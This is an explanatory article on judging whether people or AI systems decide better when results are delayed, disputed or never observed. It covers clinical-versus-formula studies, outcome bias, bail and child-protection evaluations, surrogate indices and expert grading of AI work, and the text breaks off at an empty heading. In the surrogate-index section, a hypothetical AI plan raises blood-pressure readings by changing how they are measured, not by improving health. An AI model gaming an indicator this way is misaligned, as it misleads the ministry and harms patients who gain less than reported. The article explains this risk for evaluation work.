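# Comparing human and AI decision quality when outcomes are delayed, ambiguous or counterfactual

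## What a human–AI comparison needs and how outcomes go missing

Researchers compare the decisions of people and AI systems to learn which should make a given kind of choice, or how much weight each one's advice deserves. They usually give both the same cases, wait for the results and count who was right more often. This method suits questions such as whether a patient has a disease or a borrower will repay a loan. It is poorly suited to choices such as which policy a government should adopt, which market a company should enter or which line of research a laboratory should fund. The result of such a choice may come years later, informed people may dispute it, and nobody sees what the rejected option would have done. Researchers then need a substitute for the missing result, and their verdict on people and AI can depend on which substitute they pick.

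### Scoring people and formulas on the same cases

The method is older than modern AI. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for it in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. A clinician, by which Meehl meant a trained human judge, weighs the facts informally. A formula or table combines them by a fixed rule, so the same facts always give the same prediction. William Grove's retrospective, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), credits Meehl with making the contest between the two central to applied psychology.

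Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 freshmen who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939, one of those Meehl reviewed, shows the steps. For each student, a clerk put high school rank and a college aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Experienced counsellors predicted the same students' grades on an eight-point scale. They had the clerk's two numbers as well as personality and interest questionnaires, other test scores, an eight-page form and an interview. At the end of the first quarter, Sarbin correlated both sets of predictions with the grades. For women, the correlations were nearly identical, at 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the equation. For men, they were 0.35 and 0.45, so the counsellors' predictions accounted for about 12% of the variation in grades and the equation's for about 20%.

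In a Meehl-style comparison, people and a formula judge the same cases from comparable information, and a researcher scores both against the same known outcomes. The observed outcome used for scoring is called the criterion. In Sarbin's study, it was first-quarter grades.

Meehl found 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria were. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate, according to the excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later wrote in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. But Meehl was cautious about generalizing the finding, because nearly all the studies predicted one of three things: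 success in school or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

The literature later grew much larger, and *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. As Grove and Meehl explain, these studies contained 617 comparisons, so the researchers took the median difference within each study and converted it to a common scale. They counted any difference smaller than 0.1 as a tie, which is roughly the difference between a clinician who is right in 50% of cases and a formula that is right in 60%. By this rule, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and 64 were ties.

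On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The cut-off for a substantial win is somewhat arbitrary, and Grove and colleagues put the share of studies in which the formula won substantially at 33% to 47%, depending on the analysis. The eight studies that clinicians won had no obvious feature in common, so they do not identify a field in which human judgment is reliably better. In most of the studies the clinicians had information that the formula lacked, and the formula never had information that the clinicians lacked. A tie in a study where clinicians had more information suggests that they gained little from it.

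### What the test requires

The tally of 64 to 8 is informative because the studies met certain conditions, the most obvious being that they covered many similar cases. If the clinician is right 50% of the time, the formula is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, then on a single case the probability that only the formula is right is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability that only the clinician is right is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The rest of the time, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't show a difference between them. One case is therefore almost useless as a test, but over 100 cases the formula comes out ahead about nine times in ten.

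The two sides also need comparable information. Grove and Meehl write that the meta-analysis excluded any study in which each side had information the other lacked. It included studies in which the clinicians had more information, since that advantage could not explain a win for the formula. Both sides must also answer every case. In a study of parole in Illinois, published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted 21 favourable and unfavourable facts about each prisoner, while prison psychiatrists gave their own opinions. Two psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of the cases where they predicted success, compared with 76% for the count. They were right in only 30% and 51% of the cases where they predicted failure, compared with 69% for the count. But the psychiatrists had left an unknown number of prisoners in a "doubtful" category, so their higher accuracy when predicting success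 may reflect an easier set of cases.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) stresses that Meehl's result applies above all to problems with a small, fixed set of possible outcomes. The data must also be machine-readable. Language models have loosened the data requirement because they accept reports and transcripts as input, but they have not shortened the list of possible outcomes. Predicting whether a parolee will break parole meets the outcome condition, as do forecasting tournament questions, which have definite answers. A minister's request for advice on preventing illness does not, because the response can be a plan that nobody had listed beforehand.

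Both sides must accept the criterion, which is hard if one of them supplies it. A 1941 hospital study compared a 30-item scale with psychiatrists' predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. A staff meeting afterwards decided how well each patient had done. Grove and Meehl infer that the psychiatrists' earlier opinions probably influenced those decisions, which would have raised the psychiatrists' score. The scale still did better. Among patients who went into remission, it was right for 90% and the psychiatrists were right for 52%. If the psychiatrists had won narrowly, the study would have shown very little, because that influence could have accounted for their lead.

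Finally, the judgment must not change the outcome. A student's grades are the same whether a clerk or a counsellor predicted them, as long as nobody acts on the prediction. But hospitals, courts and schools do act on predictions. If an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, leads a nurse to treat the patient early and the patient stays well, the record may show a false alarm. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that a prediction system in use is therefore a policy intervention, and that its accuracy on past data does not show that it helps anyone. They point to Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, where an observational study suggested weak or no effects on students' success. The old studies had this problem too, since Burgess could follow only prisoners whom the board had released.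 Modern studies of bail have the same gap.

### A ministry with two programmes

Suppose a health ministry has money for one ten-year prevention programme. Programme *a* pays pharmacies to find and treat high blood pressure. Programme *b* opens clinics that help smokers quit. The ministry's officials recommend *a*, and an AI system given the same files recommends *b*. The minister wants to know whose advice is better, in this case and in general.

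The ministry's first difficulty is a delayed outcome, which is a result that becomes known too late to guide the choice of who should decide. Sarbin waited one academic quarter for the grades, but the ministry would wait ten years, and by then the officials would have moved to other posts and newer systems would have replaced the AI. Shorter delays also cause trouble in ordinary business. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that must decide today whether a claim needs a specialist, although the relevant facts will emerge over months or years.

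Outcomes can also be ambiguous, meaning that informed people cannot agree whether they are good or bad. After ten years, heart attacks might have fallen sharply in prosperous cities but hardly at all in poor districts, with the programme over budget. An economist who adds up the years of healthy life might call this a good result, while a public health officer whose main concern is the gap between rich and poor might call it a failure. Both would be reading the figures correctly, and more data will not help if they disagree about aims. Liu and colleagues describe a real case in the allocation of housing vouchers in the United States. The priority rules reflect a loose mix of values, including local ties, health needs and older ideas of who deserves help, and no one had specified a single housing outcome for the rules to serve. Even if an algorithm predicted one such outcome perfectly, people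 could still disagree about whether it was the right one to predict.

Waiting ends the delay, and agreeing in advance on what to measure can remove much of the ambiguity. Neither gives the ministry the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under the option not chosen.

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let Y(a) be the result if the ministry adopts programme *a*, and Y(b) the result if it adopts *b*. Say that everyone has agreed to measure both in years of healthy life gained. The officials recommended the programme with the better result if the quality gap

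Y(a) − Y(b)

is greater than zero, and the AI did if it is less than zero. If the ministry adopts *a*, it eventually observes Y(a). If it adopts *b*, it observes Y(b). It cannot do both with the same country in the same ten years, so one of the two terms is always missing and the gap is never observed. The table gives two situations that would look identical to the ministry after it had followed its officials.

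| | Y(a), observed | Y(b), never observed | Gap | Better recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 9,000 | 6,000 | +3,000 | Officials |
| Situation 2 | 9,000 | 12,000 | −3,000 | AI |

Nine thousand years of healthy life would look respectable in an annual report in either case, but we can't tell from that figure alone who gave the better advice.

Sarbin did not have this problem because a student's grade did not depend on the prediction. In the same notation, each student had a single Y, and Sarbin could measure both the counsellor's error and the equation's error from it. The ministry's choice, however, determines which of two possible results occurs. If the officials and the AI recommend the same programme, its result cannot show which of them chooses better. Only their disagreements could show that, and in those cases the ministry sees the result of only the programme it chose.

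Splitting the country between the programmes does not measure the gap for any one place. If the north adopts *a* and the south adopts *b*, the ministry has Y(a) for the north and Y(b) for the south, but the two regions already differed before the programmes began. If the ministry randomly assigned many districts to the two programmes, it could estimate the average gap across them. That average is a different quantity from the gap for one national decision, though it may be more useful.

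### Good decisions that turn out badly

Even a ministry that somehow learned both Y(a) and Y(b) would not have measured the quality of its decision. It made the decision with the information it had at the start, and much of what happened afterwards was chance. On the standard account in decision theory, the ministry should choose *a* if the expected value of Y(a), given that information, is higher than the expected value of Y(b). The expected value is the average over all the ways that things might go, each weighted by its probability. The actual gap reflects only the way that things went. A small bet shows the difference:

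- Choice: an 80% chance of $300, worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, instead of a certain $200.
- Result: the losing 20% comes up, and the bettor gets nothing.

For anyone who wants the most money on average, the bet was right and remains right after the loss. (A person who badly needed $200 could reasonably have refused it, which is why a judgment of quality has to take in the decision maker's aims as well as the odds.)

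People readily accept this distinction but then fail to apply it. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) provides the classic evidence, from five experiments. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated decisions in 15 medical cases on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The researchers told them to rate the thinking behind each decision and gave them the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success than after a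 failure. Near the end of the study, the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, in which case a death would be fair evidence of a mistake. Baron and Hershey designed their third experiment to rule this out. They used simple gambles and told their 40 subjects that a fair roulette wheel settled each one and that the person choosing knew no more than the subjects did. On a scale from −30 to 30, the choice to take the $300 bet above scored 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost.

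The researchers could also reveal the counterfactual outcome of the gambles, which the ministry cannot do for its programmes. When a man in the story took the certain $200, subjects rated the choice at 15.1 if they learned that the bet would have lost and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. Across all such pairs, the forgone result changed ratings by about 5 points, half as much as the actual result did. So a reviewer who did know Y(b) might well mark the officials down unfairly because the rejected programme would have had a lucky decade.

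The last experiment is closest to the minister's problem because it concerned whom to trust with the next decision. The subjects, 111 members of a class on decision-making, imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. Each would receive $20 if the card was red. Half the cards in one deck were red, and the mix in the other was unknown. The subjects stated how much they would pay, or would need to receive, to let that student choose again. After two wins, 18 subjects became more willing to let the student choose and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The pattern held even when the loser had left the unknown deck after it produced a black card, which was better reasoning than that of the winner, who had left it after a red one.

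These were small samples of students at one university, but the central finding held in a larger study. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation cases online with 692 people, after registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure or remember an earlier rating. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, a large effect. Among participants who said outcomes should not be considered, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

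Baron and Hershey describe two circumstances in which it is still reasonable to learn from outcomes. If an evaluator does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result can be a sign, though a fallible one, that the decision maker overlooked something. Results from a series of similar decisions also give information about the odds. Meehl-style comparisons rely on such a series, because good and bad luck largely cancel over hundreds of students or parolees, but the ministry has one decision and would have only one result.

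### Two questions for any substitute

Without a criterion, researchers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For the ministry this might be an expert panel's rating of the two recommendations, or patients' blood pressure after one year. A proxy's validity is how well it tracks the result it stands for, and is the first thing to check. Panel members can agree closely on which plan looks better and still be wrong about which one would prevent more illness.

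The second is whether it tracks them equally well for people and for AI. In a comparison,

measured gap = true gap + (error for AI − error for people).

If a panel overrates every plan by five points out of a hundred, the errors cancel when the AI's plans are compared with the officials'. But if it overrates only the AI's plans by five points, because they are better written, the AI will score five points higher when the plans are equally good. The panel's ratings might still track results closely within each group, so checking either group alone would not reveal the bias.

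## Estimating results that were never observed

A statistical estimate is the closest substitute for a missing result. Researchers look for similar cases in which somebody chose the other option and use their results. They have developed these methods furthest for bail, where courts decide thousands of similar cases and record what released defendants do next.

### Selective labels in bail

When a judge releases an arrested person before trial, the court later learns whether they returned for the hearing and whether police arrested them again. When the judge detains the person, nobody learns what they would have done if released. Data like these have selective labels, meaning that earlier human decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core problem, which is that the data for judging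 a new system come from the same decision process that people want to improve.

The gap matters because judges do not detain people at random. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one threatens a witness in the courtroom. The judge detains that one and releases the other, who behaves well. An algorithm trained on released defendants learns that defendants with such files are safe to release, so it would release both. A researcher who tests it only on released defendants would count the second release as a success and miss the mistake of releasing the defendant who made the threat.

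Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, state the problem formally. Let t(X) be the algorithm's prediction from the file X, let Y* be what the defendant would do if released, and let D = 1 mean release. The researcher wants the error rate among all defendants, P(Y* ≠ t(X)), but can measure only

P(Y* ≠ t(X) | D = 1),

the error rate among those whom judges released. Collecting more cases does not bring the two together. Even the recorded labels are imperfect, since, as Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, point out, a model may predict re-arrest when the judge cares about reoffending.

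### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces contraction, a method for comparing an algorithm with judges using only recorded outcomes. It works where some judges release people more readily than others and cases reach judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

Imagine that each judge hears 1,000 cases. The most lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail, meaning that they miss court or commit a new crime. A stricter judge releases 700, of whom 105 fail. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

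1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since all their outcomes are known.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk.
3. Detain the riskiest 200 on paper, which leaves 700 released, as many as the stricter judge released.
4. Count the failures among those 700 and compare the number with the stricter judge's 105.

If 90 of the 200 had failed, 90 failures remain. The algorithm therefore results in 15 fewer failures than the stricter judge at the same detention rate, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what a detained person would have done.

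The method can test an algorithm only when the algorithm is stricter than the most lenient judge. It also keeps that judge's 100 detentions, including any based on what the judge noticed in the courtroom. An algorithm working alone might have released the defendant who threatened a witness. The 90 failures therefore result from the lenient judge's and the algorithm's decisions combined, and the algorithm alone could have had more or fewer.

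*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. The researchers checked violent crime and racial disparities because a judge may care about them more than about the outcome the algorithm predicts. But the simulation let the algorithm reorder all defendants, including those judges had jailed, so the figures rest partly on estimates of how jailed people would have behaved if released.

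Later work on the same city supports a more modest conclusion. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This estimate does not measure how much an algorithm would reduce crime or jailing.

Differences between judges might seem to offer more than contraction takes from them. Chen and colleagues asked when they reveal the failure rate of all defendants, detained ones included. If every file in the example looks alike, their formula reduces to the extra failures under the lenient judge divided by the extra releases:

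(180 − 105) / (900 − 700) = 37.5%.

If the lenient judge releases everyone whom the stricter one would, the 37.5% estimate is the failure rate of the defendants on whom the two disagree. It equals the rate for all defendants only if information that judges notice but the files omit does not make judges disagree more about risky defendants than about safe ones. That condition fails here. The lenient judge's 1,000 cases include 180 known failures and 100 unknown outcomes, so the overall rate must be between 18% and 28%. Competent judges would produce this pattern because they would agree about safe defendants and disagree about risky ones. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for most uses and derive bounds for when it fails.

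### Randomizing the advice

An experiment can replace some of these assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history, scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Another rule turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation, and their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

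The judge made every decision, so labels are missing both with and without the advice, but randomization still makes the effect of the advice measurable. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, including N people who would behave well if released. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 600 of these people without the advice and 620 with it, the number of needless bail decisions falls from N − 600 to N − 620, a drop of 20 whatever N is. In the actual experiment, the advice did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The judge followed the recommendation only about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it.

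No group in the experiment left the decision to the formula. Its accuracy relative to the judge therefore has to come from cases where the two disagreed. These are the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation:

| | Formula: release | Formula: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: release | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In 195 cases the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended bail, and the court knows how those people behaved. In another 89 cases the judge required bail when the formula would not have, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if they had been released on a signature instead.

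A simplified calculation shows how far the known cases can settle the question. Let m be the number of the 195 who misbehaved. The judge made m errors in those cases and the formula made 195 − m. The best possibility for the formula is that all 89 others would have behaved well, which would give the judge 89 errors and the formula none. Even then, the formula's errors exceed the judge's by

(195 − m) − m − 89 = 106 − 2m.

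If fewer than 53 of the 195 (about 27%) misbehaved, the formula did worse no matter what the 89 would have done. For comparison, in the whole sample 18% of people missed court, 25% committed a new crime and 5% committed a violent one. Ben-Michael and colleagues tightened such bounds by using both groups and the details of each case. They found that the formula alone made significantly more errors than the judge in classifying people by whether they would miss court or commit a violent crime.

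This result does not necessarily contradict the New York one, because the comparisons differ. Kleinberg and colleagues could hold the jailing rate fixed. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in 36% of the 943 cases and the judge required it in 25%, so some of the formula's extra errors may come from a stricter cut-off rather than a worse ranking of people. The error rate also counts needless bail as equal to a missed hearing or a violent crime, and different weights could change which performed better. A large language model tested in the study also classified people less accurately than the judge, but it dates from 2024 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

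The Wisconsin data concern one judge. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial with hundreds of social workers in an American county and a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five had minutes to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and investigated roughly 30%. For a random set of reported families, the teams could consult an algorithm that gave a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than those in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

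Hospital records are a good criterion here because they cover children whom nobody investigated and do not depend on the child-protection agency's opinion of its own decisions. An agency that used foster care placements instead would be judging its decisions partly by its own later choices.

Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they put bounds on how well it could have done without human oversight. Unlike in bail, every child could have a hospital record, but only under the choice that the team made. If the team left a family alone and the algorithm would have sent an investigator, the outcome without a visit is recorded, but the outcome with a visit can only be estimated as a range. Grimon and Mills separately tested whether the agency should have required an investigation above some score. In both analyses,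 workers with the algorithm's support probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

Grimon and Mills suggest this is because the algorithm predicted how much danger a child was in, while workers could also consider how much a visit would reduce the danger. A family might have a high score because of its history, even though another investigation would change little. In the health ministry's notation, an accurate forecast of Y(b) does not give the gap Y(a) − Y(b). Randomization provides direct evidence that support helped the workers, but the conclusion about the algorithm alone is less secure because it needs additional assumptions or bounds.

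### Importance weighting and overlap

Many decisions have more than two options. If researchers know how often past decision makers chose each one, they can estimate a new policy's results by importance weighting. Let μ(a | x) be the probability that past decision makers took action a in a case with recorded features x, and let π(a | x) be the probability that the new policy would take it. For n past cases with actions aᵢ and results yᵢ, the estimated average result under the new policy is

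V = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × yᵢ.

The ratio gives a past case more weight when the new policy favours the action taken and past decision makers rarely chose it. If the new policy would have chosen a different action, the weight is zero.

Suppose that the ministry has records of 1,000 similar cases in which district offices chose how to reach people with untreated high blood pressure. An AI system would have sent a mobile clinic in every case. The offices did so in 2% of them, or 20 cases. Each of those gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the other 980 get zero. If 12 of the 20 clinics met their target, the estimated success rate is

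(1/1,000) × 50 × 12 = 60%.

The estimate depends on about 20 records, although its denominator is 1,000. One more success would have raised it by five percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 81%. If the officials favoured an option that the offices had chosen 600 times with the same success rate, the interval for their estimate would extend about four points either side. The comparison is therefore least precise where the AI departs most from past practice, which is also where its advice could help most.

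If nobody has tried a plan, there are no records from which to estimate its results. The past probability of choosing it is zero, and the formula would require dividing by that probability. The estimate needs what statisticians call overlap, which means that every action the new policy might take must have had some chance of being chosen in similar past cases. Without overlap, adding records of other actions would not help, however many there were.

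The recorded features must also include whatever influenced both the choice and the result. If offices sent mobile clinics mainly to districts whose hospital had closed, and the closures were not in the files, the 20 cases would come from places with unusual needs. Reweighting would then count each of these unrepresentative cases 50 times.

### When nobody tried the alternative

Overlap often fails because experts agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studied hotline workers who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. If workers always turn down a certain kind of report, the agency never sees what an investigation would have found. The proposed method treats workers' decisions as labels where an analysis of past decisions suggests that different workers would agree, and uses recorded outcomes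 elsewhere. This improved a model's precision on risky cases that foster care records missed.

The method assumes that agreement among experts is a sign that they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a bias, and that the data alone are not enough to tell which is the case. The assumption may be acceptable for training a tool, but it would make a comparison between people and AI unfair, because the experts would automatically be scored as correct wherever their decision became the label.

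A more direct approach is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such judgments for 2,497 patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, the outcome of continued treatment was unknown because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or because another crisis such as organ failure had intervened. If a doctor withdraws life support because recovery looks unlikely, the patient's death does not show that the doctor was right. A model that counts every such death as a failure to recover largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment.

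For each of the 1,429 patients, three to five experts independently read a case summary and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven probability ranges, from no chance to more likely than not. Shen and colleagues measured how well models agreed with the experts on these patients, scored models against real outcomes for the other patients, and kept the two scores separate.

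The separation mattered because some models ranked patients with known outcomes by their chance of recovery about equally well, but gave quite different probabilities to the patients with unknown outcomes. Their Brier scores on the known cases also differed. (The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better.) When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, its accuracy on known cases generally fell.

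That trade-off has two possible explanations. The experts may know something about the sicker patients that can't be learned from the known cases, or they may be too pessimistic or too hopeful. The data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because no one will ever see the missing recoveries. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the annotations as evidence of what experts believe. The annotations would be a poor standard for comparing doctors with AI because the doctors' side would be supplying the answers, as it did when the staff meeting's verdicts were used in the 1941 hospital study.

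Researchers can also leave the missing outcomes blank and ask which conclusions would hold whatever those outcomes were. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) does this for the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Its frontier is the set of combinations at which an algorithm could become more accurate for one group only by becoming less accurate for another or less fair.

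Unless we assume something about how past decision makers selected cases, the data are usually compatible with a range of frontiers. Liu, Molinari and Velez work out this range when accuracy means the share of correct classifications and fairness means making the favourable decision equally often in both groups. Sometimes the data show that an existing yes-or-no algorithm cannot be on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes were. The researchers can then construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those outcomes were.

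Identifying a single frontier requires two assumptions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded attributes, whether an outcome was observed is unrelated to what it was. The second is strict overlap, meaning that for any given set of attributes, the chance of observing the outcome was safely above zero. Under both assumptions, the result holds for any measure of accuracy and fairness. In bail, the first assumption would require judges to act on nothing relevant outside the file, and the courtroom threat violates it. The work is still theoretical, with applications to come. The frontier describes what algorithms can achieve with recorded attributes, so a judge who knows more than the file contains could do better.

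### Early indicators for delayed results

None of these methods shortens the wait for a delayed outcome. For that, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a surrogate index in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). It combines several early results into a prediction of the late one. The researcher starts with older data that contain both, and estimates the average late result Y for each combination of early results S and background features X:

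h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

In a new experiment, the researcher measures only the early results, S, uses h to turn them into an index, and compares the average index between the groups. The difference is the estimated effect on the late result, Y. For the ministry, S might include blood pressure, smoking and hospital visits after one year, and Y might be years of healthy life over ten.

The comparison between groups must be fair, which random assignment can ensure. The programme must also affect the late result only through the early results in the index. If a clinic prevents deaths without changing the first-year measurements, the index will not reflect the benefit. Early and late results must also be related in the new setting as they were in the old data. A drug that becomes available in year three could change that relationship even if the experiment was perfect.

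Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at several sites in California, where they could compare its estimates with nine years of actual employment data. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the full nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data. The standard errors were smaller because the index leaves out variation in later employment that the early results do not predict.

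This was a favourable case because the early and late results both measured employment, which job training is meant to increase. A year's blood pressure readings are a less direct guide to ten years of healthy life. One successful test also cannot show that the index will hold for a programme that works differently.

AI advice creates exactly that risk. Suppose that in the ministry's older data, each fall of 10 points in blood pressure went with half a year of extra healthy life, mostly because patients had taken their medicine and changed their diet. The officials' plan lowers average readings by 6 points, also through medicine and diet. The AI's plan lowers them by 8, but 5 of those points come from letting patients rest longer before each measurement. (Longer rest can lower a reading without changing the patient's health.)

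| | Fall in readings | Years predicted by the index | Fall in underlying pressure | Years actually gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 6 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 |
| AI | 8 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.15 |

The AI is ahead by 0.10 years on the index but is actually behind by 0.15. The readings were recorded accurately and the older relationship was real, but the AI changed the indicator in a way that past decisions had not. If the ministry asks for the plan with the best predicted index, a system that searches widely may find such methods without any intention to cheat, because they are easy ways to raise the index. Conversely, a good plan that works through something missing from the index will look worse than it is.

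Athey and colleagues offer ways to bound the bias and to check the assumption against additional outcomes, which is useful, but the ministry would have to think of the right outcome to check. The index also deals only with delay, so the ministry still has to try both plans on comparable groups to compare them.

### Choices from a short menu

These methods work best when an organization makes the same kind of choice many times from a few options, different people decide similar cases differently, and the files record most of what those people knew. Bail decisions and child-protection referrals nearly meet these conditions. Loans, insurance claims and small grants to districts might too, provided the results eventually arrive and people agree on what to count.

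A strategy usually violates several of these conditions at once. The national choice between programmes *a* and *b* happens once, and earlier governments faced different populations, budgets and treatments. If the AI proposes a new combination of elements, there is no overlap. Early steps also change what later steps can achieve, so whole sequences must be compared.

Sequences use up records very quickly. Suppose that a strategy consists of ten yes-or-no decisions, and that past decision makers would have agreed with the AI half the time at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that a past case matches the AI's whole sequence is

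(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

A file of 1,000 earlier strategies would contain about one match, and few ministries or companies have that many comparable strategies. A researcher could still estimate results for the decisions within a strategy that recur, such as which districts should receive a mobile clinic. Good advice on those decisions would be some evidence in the AI's favour, but it would not establish that mobile clinics were the right national programme.

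## Expert rating of work, ideas and plans

When an AI system proposes a programme that nobody has tried, there are no past cases to reweight, but experts can still assess the proposal. The health minister could remove the names from the officials' plan and the AI's plan and ask a panel of public health experts which is better. This method can be used even when there are no results. An expert's rating is still a proxy, and its validity depends on how well experts can recognize in a written plan what will make it succeed.

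### Blind comparison of finished work

OpenAI used this method in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on ordinary professional work. The test includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task came with a human-made product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

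The main comparison covered 220 of these tasks. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, ranked the human and AI products without being told which was which, and explained their choices. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each output, for nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, while the professionals had taken nearly seven hours to do the work. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

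The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally gave its own name, so some graders may have guessed which work came from an AI.

GDPval scores rose quickly, and in April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The results table doesn't show whether people or a model did the grading. This matters because OpenAI's automated grader agreed less well with human experts when it graded OpenAI's own stronger models. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

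A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A system whose advice was slightly better than a human's nine times out of ten and disastrous the tenth would still have a 90% win rate. When OpenAI asked other experts to re-rate a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of their ratings of its work were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic".

Work that beats a rival's may still not be good enough to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organization Epoch AI do regularly, and scored the outputs against the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none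 of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard.

The difference may also come from the tasks. GDPval's requests contain the full context and specify exactly what to produce, while Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context. When OpenAI cut the GDPval requests to 42% of their length, leaving out where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. A minister who asks for a prevention strategy provides even less detail, because part of the job is deciding what the problem is.

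### What 71% agreement implies

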